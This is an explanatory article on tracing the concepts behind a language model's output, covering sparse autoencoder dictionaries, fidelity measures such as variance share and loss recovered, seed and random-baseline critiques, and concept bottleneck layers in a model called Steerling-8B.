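# Tracing the concepts behind a language model's answer and measuring how much they explain

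## Concepts, representations and what an attributed share is a share of

A language model is a neural network that predicts text one small piece at a time. Training sets the billions of numbers inside it, and nobody decides in advance what each number should stand for. Interpretability research tries to work out how the network computes its output. One approach writes the model's internal state as a sum of contributions from concepts, such as "past tense" or "Byzantine Empire", plus a part that no concept accounts for. From that sum one can calculate how much of an answer comes from the concepts. To judge a statement such as "84% of the prediction comes from concepts", a reader has to know what counts as a concept, how the internal state was divided, and what the 84% is a percentage of.

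### From text to a score for the next token

A language model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, a layer has two main parts. Attention moves information between token positions, and the multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then transforms the vector at each position separately.

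Both parts add their output to the existing vector. After any layer, the vector therefore equals the original token vector plus everything that attention and the MLPs have added so far (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). The vector at one token position and one layer is the hidden state, which papers also call a representation or an activation.

After the last layer, the model scores every token in its vocabulary. Each candidate token *y* has its own vector of weights, W_y. The model multiplies the hidden state *h* by these weights, number by number, and adds up the products:

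logit of *y* = h · W_y

The logit is a raw score that can be negative. The model converts logits to probabilities with softmax, which raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum over all tokens. With only two candidate tokens and logits of 5 and 4, the probabilities are 73% and 27%. Adding 10 to both logits leaves the probabilities unchanged because only the differences between logits matter, so a fraction of a token's logit is not the same fraction of its probability.

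### What counts as a concept

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) defines a concept as a variable paired with a description. The variable helps produce the model's output, so changing it changes the model's behaviour. The description lets a person understand what the variable represents. "Concept" has that meaning below, and the variable is usually a direction in the hidden state.

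Other definitions are looser. Barez and colleagues accept any distinct, reusable unit of information, even one that people have no words for. In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) use "concept" only for the human notion, a quality that a text has or lacks, and call the number inside the network a feature.

The percentages depend on what counts as a concept. Steerling-8B, a model built by Madsen and colleagues, has known concepts, which it learned from human-readable labels, and discovered concepts, which it formed without labels. Their measure of concept contribution counts both, so assuming that every concept in the total already has a name would be reading too much into the figure.

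A single neuron, meaning one number in a layer, seldom works as the model's half of the pair, although it is the obvious candidate. The same neuron may become active for the name of a city, for a date and for a piece of program code. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this kind of case. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions and so cannot give each feature its own dimension. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) trained very small networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When features were rare, networks could store more of them, but with interference, meaning that a measurement of one feature also includes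 traces of others.

Rarity matters because features that are active together can cancel out. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three features whose directions lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If only one feature is active, with strength 1, the readings along the three directions are 1, −½ and −½. The ReLU, a common network component, sets negative numbers to zero, which leaves the correct answer. But if all three features are active at equal strength, their vectors cancel. The result is the same as for an input with no active features, so no method can tell the two apart.

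Superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models, as Barez and colleagues point out, and polysemantic neurons do not prove it. Shi and colleagues produce such neurons without having more features than neurons. They start with two features on two neurons and rotate the feature directions by 45 degrees, so that both neurons respond to both features and no information is lost. Under either explanation, it makes sense to look for directions, which are patterns across the whole hidden state, rather than single neurons. In an example from *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), a text about the Matterhorn might produce a hidden state that lies far along the directions for "peak", "pyramid" and "symmetry" at once.

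### The basic equation

If concepts are directions, a hidden state can be written as

hidden state = (activation₁ × direction₁) + (activation₂ × direction₂) + … + remainder

or, in symbols, h = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + r.

- The direction dᵢ is a vector as long as the hidden state. It belongs to the concept and stays the same for every input.
- The activation aᵢ is a single number, the strength of the concept in this particular hidden state. For most concepts on most tokens it should be zero or close to it.
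- The remainder r is whatever is left after subtracting the concept terms from the hidden state.

The equation holds exactly for any set of directions, even random ones, because the remainder is defined as the hidden state minus the part the directions rebuild. It becomes informative when a few active directions rebuild most of the state and people can say what those directions stand for. A small remainder alone is not enough, since any 4,000 independent directions can perfectly rebuild a hidden state with 4,000 dimensions, whether or not they mean anything. Sparse autoencoders, the small networks that most often supply the directions, are designed to find directions that meet both conditions.

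Tracing concepts as directions relies on the linear representation hypothesis. In its strong form, directions are the best representation of every concept, and in its weak form, of only some concepts. Barez and colleagues find support for the weak form, for instance in experiments that change a model's behaviour by adding a single direction to its hidden states. They also cite counterexamples, such as features spread over several interacting subspaces, and so treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation rather than a law. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) describes it as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same. If information does not fit single directions, a concept trace may scatter it over several of them or leave it in the remainder.

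What an activation measures is also unsettled. *Concept Component Analysis* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) proves that the hidden state is approximately a linear mixture of the concepts' log-probabilities under certain conditions, one of which is that the text almost determines which concepts apply. If an activation measures a concept's log-probability, an activation of zero means that the concept is certainly present, because the logarithm of 1 is zero, whereas in a sparse autoencoder it means that the concept is absent.

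For the final hidden state, the equation carries over directly to the score of a token:

logit of *y* = a₁(d₁ · W_y) + a₂(d₂ · W_y) + … + r · W_y

Each concept adds or subtracts a definite amount, and so does the remainder. Many models rescale the hidden state just before this step. For a fixed input, this rescaling is close to multiplying every term by the same factor, so the result is still a sum of separate contributions from the concepts and the remainder.

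The word "residual" has two meanings in this literature. The residual stream is the whole hidden state, the running total to which the layers add. But Madsen and colleagues use "residual" for the part left over once the concepts are taken out, which other papers call reconstruction error or, in diagrams, an error node. We call this unexplained part the remainder.

### Readable, used and correctly described

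Anyone who lists a concept as a reason for a model's answer makes three claims, each of which needs its own evidence: that the information can be read from the hidden state, that the model used it for this answer, and that the label describes it correctly.

The standard test of readability is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property from hidden states. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) used probes to look for a property that a model did not need for its task. They trained sentence encoders, an older kind of model than today's language models, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. One version of the task used only past-tense sentence pairs, about 70,000 for training, so tense could not help with any judgement. They then trained a probe to tell past from present on other sentences. It was right 78 to 83% of the time, compared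 with 50% for guessing. Probes on encoders trained with the same number of unrestricted pairs did hardly better, at 80 to 83%.

Much of the tense information came from the pretrained word vectors that the encoders started with. In a separate comparison, when encoders started from random word vectors, probes predicted tense with only 60 to 63% accuracy. A probe can thus recover information that was already in a model's starting word vectors and that the model never needed for its task.

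Newer work finds a similar gap inside a large language model. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma-2-9B-Instruct under instructions to answer factual questions falsely. They ranked the directions from a sparse autoencoder twice, by how closely each matched a truth probe and by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to it. The tops of the two rankings shared only about 12% of their directions. Removing the shared directions flipped 13 to 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing directions that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. The difference narrowed to 12% against 8.5% when the researchers chose directions on half of the data and tested them on the other half, so the order of the groups is better established than the size of the differences between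 them.

A model can also use information that probes barely recover, so a failed probe is weak evidence that the model does not use that information. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that swapping some middle-layer states in image models that count objects changed the predicted count, although probes recovered little about the count from those same states.

A variable's label can mislead readers even when the variable's contribution to a logit is calculated correctly. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) notes that a probe that recovers grammatical category with high accuracy may be detecting which word is present and getting the category as a by-product. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a variable labelled "sports" that also carries information about gender.

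### The denominator

A share is a numerator over a denominator, and "share explained" leaves the denominator out. There are four common candidates:

- Variation in the hidden state: the denominator is the average squared distance of hidden states from their mean, as in the formula in *Aligned Training* (2026).
- Predictive loss: the denominator is the predictive ability that the model loses when researchers set the hidden state to zero, which is how *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, defines it.
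- One token's logit: in the version that Madsen and colleagues use, the denominator adds up the absolute sizes of what known concepts, discovered concepts and the remainder each contribute.
- Influence in a graph: the denominator is the total influence that reaches the output along the paths of an attribution graph, a diagram of which tokens and concepts feed which later ones.

These numbers cannot be compared with one another, as an invented example with a two-dimensional hidden state shows. Let h = (10, 1), and let the concepts account for (10, 0), which leaves a remainder of (0, 1). The remainder has 1/101 of the squared length of h, so the concepts seem to cover 99%. But the concepts' share of a logit depends on the token's weights, even when the hidden state and its decomposition stay the same. A token with weights (0.1, 2) has a logit of 3, of which the concepts supply 1, or 33%. For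 a token with weights (1, 0.1), the concepts supply 10 of 10.1, or 99%.

Even two figures for the share of variation reproduced may not match. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that sparse autoencoders trained on the model Qwen-2.5-7B reproduced 99.96% of the variation in its hidden states. Nearly all of that variation lay along a single direction, which the autoencoders rebuilt almost exactly, but they missed 33% of the remaining variation.

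Producing a concept trace therefore starts with a decomposition, which comes from either a dictionary of directions fitted to a finished model or a concept layer trained along with the model. One can choose a denominator and calculate the share for a particular answer only after that. If the answer took several steps, one then follows the concepts from each step to the next. The resulting trace is a hypothesis about what the model used, and it has to be tested by changing the concepts and observing the output. The remainder comes last because its contents depend on every earlier choice.

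## Fitting a concept dictionary to a trained model and measuring what it captures

Researchers can decompose a trained model's hidden states without changing its weights. They run text through the model, store the hidden states from one layer, and train a sparse autoencoder to rebuild each hidden state from a few directions. The directions it learns are the concept dictionary. Researchers then label each direction and measure how closely the rebuilt hidden states match the originals.

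### Collecting hidden states

The choice of layer determines what the dictionary can describe. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) used hidden states from five-sixths of the way through GPT-4. They expected a layer near the end to contain many features without yet being specialised for predicting the next token. Later layers can still change these hidden states, so the previous section's sum for a token's logit, which requires the final hidden state, does not apply to them.

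For some models, anyone can download dictionaries for every layer. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes a set from Google that covers five Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Each layer has separate dictionaries for the attention output, the MLP output and the hidden state after both.

Training a new dictionary for a small model takes a lot of text but little hardware. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained each dictionary on 500 million tokens in about 12 hours on a single graphics processor. Their dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B had 73,728 directions. Gao and colleagues used 40 billion tokens to train a dictionary of 16 million directions for GPT-4.

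How well a dictionary reproduces a model's hidden states also depends on the kind of text used to train it. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained dictionaries for Gemma-2 models on about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers. These reproduced roughly 15 to 20% more of the variation in hidden states than general-purpose dictionaries of the same size. A fidelity figure measured on general web text may therefore overstate how well a dictionary captures a specialised prompt.

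### Encoder, decoder and loss

A sparse autoencoder has two parts. The encoder turns a hidden state h into a list of activations, one for each direction, and the decoder turns the activations back into an approximate hidden state ĥ:

a = ReLU(E(h − b) + c)

ĥ = b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …

The matrix E has one row for each direction dᵢ, and c has one offset for each. The remainder is r = h − ĥ. The vector b is learned, is the same for every input, and was not in the previous section's basic equation. It belongs to no concept, so anyone who calculates a share has to state whether b counts towards the concepts, the remainder or neither.

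The dictionary usually has many more directions than the hidden state has dimensions. Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 dimensions, so the 73,728 directions of Korznikov and colleagues outnumber them 32 to 1. Perfect reconstruction would be trivial if all of them could be active at once, so the training loss also penalises activity:

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(a₁ + a₂ + …)

The first term is the squared length of the remainder. The second term, the L1 penalty, grows with the total activation, and the number λ sets how much the penalty counts. Training adjusts E, c, b and the directions to minimize the average loss over all the stored hidden states.

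The L1 penalty has the side effect of shrinking activations. Suppose that only one direction, of length 1, is active and that an activation of 10 would rebuild the hidden state exactly. With λ = 2, the loss for an activation a is (10 − a)² + 2a, which is smallest at a = 9. The autoencoder therefore understates the concept by a tenth, and that tenth goes into the remainder.

Two newer designs avoid this shrinkage. Gao and colleagues use TopK, which keeps the k largest activations and sets the others to zero. Their main loss is just the squared length of the remainder, because k already fixes the number of active directions. JumpReLU, the design in Gemma Scope 2, gives each direction its own learned threshold. Activations above the threshold pass through unchanged, and the rest become zero.

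If a token has four candidate activations of 5, 3, 0.7 and 0.2, a plain ReLU keeps all four, and TopK with k = 2 keeps 5 and 3. JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.5 for every direction keeps 5, 3 and 0.7. For another token, it might keep one or ten. BatchTopK, a variant of TopK, also lets the number differ between tokens because it keeps the largest activations across a whole batch.

JumpReLU needs its own penalty, on the number of active directions rather than their total strength. This number changes in jumps, so ordinary gradients don't show which way to move a threshold, and training uses approximate gradients instead. McDougall and colleagues penalise the squared difference between the number of active directions and a target. They also penalise directions that are active too often, which eliminated all those active on more than 10% of tokens.

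Large dictionaries can waste most of their capacity on dead directions, which stop activating during training. Gao and colleagues found up to 90% dead directions without countermeasures. They reduced this to 7% in the 16-million-direction dictionary by initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and by also training dead directions to model the reconstruction error left by the others.

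### Width and the number of active directions

Using more directions, or allowing more to be active at once, generally improves reconstruction but doesn't guarantee a better list of concepts. Gao and colleagues describe the extreme case of an infinitely wide dictionary with one active direction per hidden state. It could reconstruct every possible hidden state perfectly by having a separate entry for each, but it would explain nothing.

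Within the usual range of widths, a wider dictionary finds concepts that a narrower one misses. O'Neill and colleagues cite an example from Anthropic's work on Claude 3 Sonnet. The model could list all the London boroughs, but a dictionary with 34 million directions had features for only about 60% of them. If a borough is missing from a trace built on that dictionary, its absence is weak evidence that the model was not representing it.

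Larger dictionaries also divide concepts more finely. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) reports that earlier research found larger dictionaries add both features that smaller ones lack and narrower versions of features that smaller ones already have. So a larger dictionary can split one broad concept in a trace into several narrow ones, even though the model has not changed.

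The evidence on readability is mixed. In GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues found that simple word patterns described directions less well as the number of active directions rose. In Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues found that more active directions improved fidelity with little effect on readability scores. The two groups measured different things, since the descriptions in Gemma Scope 2 come from a language model and can express more than a word pattern. Whatever the score, a trace with 150 concepts per token takes longer to read than one with 10, and Gemma Scope 2 offers both settings.

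### Labelling the directions

A dictionary has too many directions for people to label by hand, so a language model usually writes the labels. For each direction, Korznikov and colleagues collected up to 15 passages that activated it most strongly and asked GPT-4o-mini what they had in common. A separate GPT-4o-mini model then received this label and 100 test passages, half of which activated the direction, and predicted which ones did. The label's score is the accuracy of these predictions, and random guessing would score 50%.

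A label can score well and still be too broad. Gao and colleagues describe a direction that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". A label that covered every use of "stop" scored well under an earlier method, because it included all the right cases and the method gave too little weight to the wrong ones. Testing on random passages has a similar weakness, since few of them contain the near misses that would show that a label is too broad.

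Labels based only on the strongest activations may also fail to describe the weaker ones, so O'Neill and colleagues sample passages from every tenth of the activation range. They also show the labelling model which output tokens the direction promotes, so that the label can reflect what the direction does as well as when it is active.

### Variance share

The most common measure of fidelity compares the average squared error with the spread of the hidden states around their mean *m*:

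variance share = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − m‖²)

The subtracted fraction is called the "fraction of variance unexplained", or FVU. The variance share is 100% for perfect reconstruction and 0% for always guessing the mean.

An example with one hidden state shows why the mean matters. Let the hidden state be h = (3, 4), its reconstruction (3, 3) and the mean (3, 2). The squared error is 1, which is 4% of the squared length of h, 25. But h is only 2 units from the mean, so the error is 25% of the squared distance between them, 4. The same reconstruction could therefore be reported as explaining 96% or 75%, depending on whether the mean is subtracted. The lower figure is more informative because always guessing the mean would already get the first number right and half of the second.

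Even after subtracting the mean, there is more than one way to average the unexplained fraction over hidden states. Suppose one hidden state has a squared distance of 100 from the mean and a squared error of 10, and another has a squared distance of 4 and a squared error of 2. Summing the errors and the distances before dividing gives 12/104, or about 12% unexplained. Dividing separately for each hidden state gives 10% and 50%, which average to 30%.

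In a forum post, the interpretability researcher Heimersheim pointed out that both versions were in use under the same name. Heimersheim preferred the first, which matches the standard statistical definition, while the software packages SAELens and SAEBench used the second. A third version calculates the fraction for each dimension separately and then averages the results. For the dictionaries Heimersheim checked, the first two definitions were roughly proportional within a layer, so they ranked dictionaries similarly, and the main danger was comparing scores calculated with different definitions.

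In an experiment on Pythia-70M, a small language model, Heimersheim mistakenly used one definition of explained variance for clustering and another for dictionaries. The experiment sorted hidden states into 4,096 or 16,384 clusters and replaced each state with the centre of its cluster. At first, clustering seemed to explain up to 90% of the variance, which only dictionaries with more than 100 active directions could match. With the same definition for both, clustering explained 72 to 87%, about as much as basic sparse autoencoders and less than better ones, which often exceeded 90%.

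The corrected result is still a useful benchmark, although it comes from what Heimersheim called a weekend experiment. Clustering assigns each hidden state exactly one entry, so it does not add concepts together. If clustering can explain 72% or more of the variance, a dictionary's variance share of 80% does not show that hidden states are sums of concepts.

### Loss recovered

Reconstruction can be accurate on average and still lose the small part of a hidden state that a prediction depends on. A second measure is therefore the model's predictive loss on text when the reconstruction replaces the hidden state. Predictive loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token, so lower is better.

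O'Neill and colleagues give the usual formula:

loss recovered = 1 − (reconstructed loss − clean loss) / (ablated loss − clean loss)

The clean loss comes from the unaltered model, and the ablated loss comes from a model whose hidden state has been set to a neutral value, usually zero. If the clean loss is 2.0, the loss with the dictionary's reconstruction is 2.3 and the loss with zeros is 12.0, then the loss recovered is 1 − 0.3/10, or 97%. Using the mean hidden state instead of zeros might give an ablated loss of only 5.0, which would lower the loss recovered to 1 − 0.3/3, or 90%, even though the dictionary and its predictions are the same.

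Replacing the hidden state with zeros is an easy baseline to beat because that state never occurs in normal use and the model predicts very badly from it. Gao and colleagues objected to the measure for this reason in 2024. Measured against zeros, their GPT-4 dictionary recovered 98.2% of the loss. They preferred to estimate how much computing power it would take to train a model that predicted only as well as GPT-4 did with the dictionary's reconstruction substituted in, which was 10% of what had gone into GPT-4. The second figure shows much more clearly how much the substitution worsened GPT-4's predictions.

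McDougall and colleagues avoid the baseline by reporting the increase in loss itself, which would be 0.3 in the example. If the loss uses natural logarithms, this increase means that the geometric average of the model's probabilities for the actual next tokens fell by about 26%, since e^−0.3 is about 0.74.

In Gemma Scope 2, this increase was consistently larger for dictionaries of the hidden state than for those of attention or MLP outputs, even though the fraction of variance unexplained was about the same. The same unexplained fraction can therefore harm the model's predictions more in one place than in another. One likely reason is that the hidden state carries everything later layers receive, while an attention or MLP output is only one addition to it.

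Korznikov and colleagues' 2026 dictionaries for hidden states reproduced 85% of the variance at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and 89% at layer 19, with an average of 160 active directions. These figures are only weak evidence that the directions are the right ones.

### Different seeds, different directions

A setting called the seed determines the random numbers from which training starts. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) kept the model and data the same and changed only the seed. Two dictionaries of about 131,000 features each for Llama 3 8B shared only about 30% of their features. The TopK design was more sensitive to the seed than ReLU with an L1 penalty.

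Two decompositions can fit the same hidden state equally well. For example, the hidden state (3, 3) is 3 × (1, 0) plus 3 × (0, 1). It is also 4.24 × (0.71, 0.71), up to rounding. A researcher might label the two directions in the first dictionary "red" and "square", and the single direction in the second "red square". Neither decomposition leaves a remainder, so the variance share is 100% for both. A sparsity penalty favours the single direction because it uses one activation instead of two, even if the model handles colour and shape separately.

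The choice of dictionary affects which concepts are listed more than it affects their total contribution. If both dictionaries rebuild the same vector, each one's concepts add the same total to every logit, but a reader would see different reasons for the answer. The overall share explained can therefore be stable across seeds even when the individual concepts and their contributions are not.

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) reports that dictionaries do not find a complete set of basic units. Adding some directions from larger dictionaries to smaller ones improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionaries had been incomplete. A second sparse autoencoder, trained on the directions of the first, split a direction for "Einstein" into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", which suggests that a concept that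 looks basic in one dictionary may be a combination in another.

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data and assumptions leave only one possible value for it. Liu and colleagues point out that the concepts behind a hidden state are not identifiable without further constraints, because many sets of concepts could produce the same state. Sparsity can make the solution unique under ideal conditions, but with limited data and imperfect training, several sparse solutions may fit equally well.

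Explanations other than dictionaries can also fail to be unique. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) studied networks that computed simple logical functions and were small enough for every candidate explanation to be listed. Several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, a single circuit allowed more than one interpretation, and the same algorithm could match different parts of a network. If explanations are not unique even in networks this small, good reconstruction cannot show that a large model's dictionary is the only correct one.

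Méloux and colleagues also consider whether an explanation needs to be unique. An explanation may be good enough for many purposes if it predicts the model's behaviour and lets people change it. On that view, two traces with different concepts can both be useful if each passes these tests. However, a fitted dictionary cannot identify the single reason for an answer.

Anyone producing a trace can at least check whether its main concepts reappear in a dictionary trained with another seed. Gemma Scope 2 includes extra seeds for some of its dictionaries, so this check does not always require training a new one.

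### Random baselines

Korznikov and colleagues asked whether the usual tests could tell a trained dictionary from a partly random one. They began with artificial data, for which they knew the correct dictionary. Each artificial hidden state had 100 dimensions and was a sum of about 20 active directions from a set of 3,200 randomly generated ones. They gave the autoencoders the correct dictionary size and number of active directions.

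When all directions were equally common, three of the four designs reproduced about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the true directions. A direction counted as recovered if its cosine similarity with a learned one exceeded 0.8 (1 means the same direction). BatchTopK, one of the three, recovered 3 out of 3,200, while the fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9%. In a more realistic version, where some directions were much rarer than others, all four designs reproduced about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the other three recovered 7 to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

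For real language models nobody knows the true directions, so the researchers built three handicapped versions of each dictionary:

- Frozen decoder: the directions stay at random values, and only the encoder learns.
- Frozen encoder: random weights determine what each direction responds to, and training can change only the thresholds and the decoder.
- Soft-frozen decoder: the directions can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points.

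They compared these with fully trained dictionaries on several tests. One-direction probing picks the direction that best matches a concept and measures how accurately it detects that concept. Five-direction probing uses the best five. Causal editing swaps activations between, say, "Paris" and "Tokyo". A successful edit changes the country the model gives for the city and leaves other facts, such as the language, unchanged. The table gives the results for BatchTopK at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 160 active directions.

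| Dictionary | Variance share | One-direction probing | Five-direction probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Label scores did not separate trained from random dictionaries well either. The mean was 0.88 for the soft-frozen dictionary and 0.90 for the fully trained one.

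Korznikov and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that the baselines "match" trained dictionaries. No single baseline matched the trained dictionary on every measure. The frozen decoder came close on one-direction probing but fell far behind on causal editing. The soft-frozen decoder came close on causal editing but fell far behind on five-direction probing. Across 30 comparisons on two models, the trained dictionaries had a significantly higher variance share every time. They were also significantly better in 21 comparisons for one-direction probing and in 20 for causal editing.

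The soft-frozen version is also less random than its name suggests, because a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have 36% of its squared length in a direction learned in training. Korznikov and colleagues partly answer this objection with a stricter limit of 0.95, which leaves only about 10%. Under that limit, the score for causal editing fell from 0.73 to 0.68 and the score for one-direction probing fell from 0.66 to 0.64. So dictionaries with little opportunity to learn directions still score fairly high on these tests.

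TopK's success on artificial data did not carry over to Gemma-2-2B, where its frozen versions were again competitive with the trained one. The researchers describe their results as a criticism of how the field evaluates dictionaries, not as a verdict against sparse autoencoders.

An earlier paper, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025), randomised the language model instead of the dictionary. It fitted dictionaries to Pythia models with random weights. In many settings, their reconstruction and label scores were similar to those of dictionaries fitted to trained models. A commenter in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* summarised replies from other interpretability researchers, including Adam Karvonen and Sam Marks, who accepted the results but thought the automatic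 labelling procedure partly explained them. The commenter added that dictionaries may learn features of the text rather than of the model. If so, a readable label is poor evidence that the model has learned the concept.

Peng and colleagues defend dictionaries by arguing that the negative results concern tasks in which someone names a concept in advance, such as detecting whether a text mentions dogs. Simpler methods often do better there. They think dictionaries are more useful for finding concepts that nobody thought to look for. That is a good reason to use a dictionary for the first draft of a trace, but it does not resolve the doubt, raised by the random baselines, about whether the directions a dictionary finds are the model's own.

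Unreliable tests are part of the problem. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited six of the evaluations in SAEBench. When one-direction probing was repeated on an unchanged dictionary, scores varied so much that a difference of less than about 0.035 between two single runs is unreliable. On two other tests, scores sometimes fell as a dictionary trained longer. Chanin then trained four similar dictionary designs with three seeds each, and on several tests a different design scored best for each seed.

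The most reliable quality test was a version of probing that uses 113 datasets instead of 5, but even this test separated similar designs poorly. A dictionary's benchmark score is therefore easier to interpret alongside a frozen baseline's score and the spread across several runs.

### Other ways to split a hidden state

Liu and colleagues' Concept Component Analysis keeps the autoencoder but treats its activations as estimates of the concepts' log-probabilities. The encoder therefore has no ReLU, and the sparsity penalty applies to approximate probabilities rather than to the activations.

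Liu and colleagues tested the method on 27 contrasts between texts that differ in a single concept. For each contrast, they trained a classifier to estimate the concept's log-probability and correlated its output with the matching activation. The correlations were about 0.70 to 0.80 for the best version of their method and 0.60 to 0.70 for sparse autoencoders. This comparison favours a method designed to recover log-probabilities. On a separate set of 113 classification tasks with few training examples, their method often scored higher, but the differences were not statistically significant.

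A method from October 2026 does without a learned dictionary. Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, split the representation of a word into parts by taking averages. They used words such as "walk" that can be a noun or a verb, and wrote each hidden state as

hidden state = overall mean + word + class + interaction + context

The word part is what uses of "walk" share, and the class part is what verbs share. The interaction is specific to "walk" as a verb, and the context part is whatever distinguishes one occurrence from another.

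Suppose each hidden state is a single number, and "walk" averages 6 as a noun and 10 as a verb, while "run" averages 2 as both. The overall mean is 5. "Walk" averages 8, so its word part is 3, and verbs average 6, so their class part is 1. The overall mean and these two parts add up to 9. The actual average for "walk" as a verb is 10, which leaves an interaction of 1.

Houghton and colleagues applied this to six language models, comparing nouns with verbs and subjects with objects. The word accounted for 19 to 38% of the variation in a token's representation, the class for 1 to 3% and the interaction for 2 to 8%. The interaction was almost absent before the first layer and grew with depth. When the researchers removed the word and class parts at the last layer of the two largest models, a probe could still tell noun uses from verb uses with 90 to 94% accuracy, so the interaction was not just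 noise.

The averages need no random starting point, and each part has a clear meaning from the start. But someone has to choose the categories in advance, and the method does not capture concepts outside them. It assigns the remaining 56 to 72% of the variation to the context and does not divide it further.

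## Training a model with a concept layer built in

Dictionaries and averages describe an already trained model, and nothing in its training encouraged the hidden states to split into concepts people can name. The alternative is to train the model from the start with a concept layer, which rewrites the final hidden state as a sum of concepts before the model scores tokens.

### Concept bottleneck models

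Concept layers go back to the concept bottleneck models that Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020. As Madsen and colleagues describe the design, one part of the network turns an input into a list of concept activations, and a second part predicts the answer from that list alone:

input → concepts → answer

Each training example needs labels for both the correct answer and the concepts present, and each kind of label has its own loss. A bird classifier of this type might use "webbed feet" and "hooked beak" as concepts. If it wrongly detects webbed feet in a photo of a hawk, a user can set that activation to zero and rerun the second part of the model, which predicts the species from the concepts. In the original version, the second part is linear, so the score for each species is a weighted sum of the concept activations.

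No list of concepts covers everything a model needs to write text, though a short one may be enough to tell birds apart. In 2024, Guide Labs co-founder Ismail and colleagues adapted the design to models that generate data. They added a channel of unlabelled concepts for information the labelled ones lack. An extra loss pushes the directions in this channel towards right angles with those of the labelled concepts, so that the two channels hold different information.

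In 2025, Sun and colleagues built concept bottleneck language models for classifying text. They used ChatGPT to define a small set of concepts for each task, such as world, sport, business and technology for sorting news stories. Madsen and colleagues considered such lists far too narrow for a model trained on web text, code and scientific writing.

### Steerling-8B, step by step

Guide Labs, where Madsen and colleagues work, built both channels into a language model with about 8 billion parameters. The release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), describes three pathways from the hidden state to the output: known concepts, discovered concepts and a remainder.

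Steerling is a diffusion language model. It learns to fill in masked tokens rather than predict the next one. It writes text in blocks of 64 tokens and can fill the positions within a block in any order. This makes little difference to the concept layer, because each position still has a final hidden state h, here with 4,096 dimensions, which a linear map turns into logits. Madsen and colleagues also trained ordinary next-token models with the same layer.

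Two small networks, called heads, read h and produce one activation for each concept:

k = σ(f(h)), for 33,732 known concepts

u = σ(g(h)), for 101,196 discovered concepts

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Every concept also has a learned direction, Kᵢ if it is known and Uⱼ if it is discovered. From these the layer calculates the known part k̂, the discovered part û and the remainder r:

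k̂ = k₁K₁ + k₂K₂ + …

û = u₁U₁ + u₂U₂ + …

r = h − k̂ − û

The output map receives the sum h̄ = k̂ + û + r, so the logit of a token *y* has three parts:

logit of *y* = k̂ · W_y + û · W_y + r · W_y

As an invented example, suppose h = (3, 2). The known concept "sailing" has direction (4, 0) and activation 0.5, so it contributes (2, 0). A discovered concept with direction (0, 2) and activation 0.75 contributes (0, 1.5), which leaves a remainder of (1, 0.5). If the token "harbour" has weights (2, 1), its logit is 8, to which "sailing" contributes 4, the discovered concept 1.5 and the remainder 2.5.

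As with a dictionary fitted to the final hidden state, this sum is exact by definition. Substituting the definition of r into h̄ gives h̄ = h, as Madsen and colleagues note. Deleting the whole concept layer from the finished model would therefore leave its ordinary predictions unchanged. The layer matters when a user edits an activation and holds the remainder fixed, which changes each logit by a known amount. It also matters during training, which can push the model to put most of h into the concepts and to keep the known concepts close to their labels.

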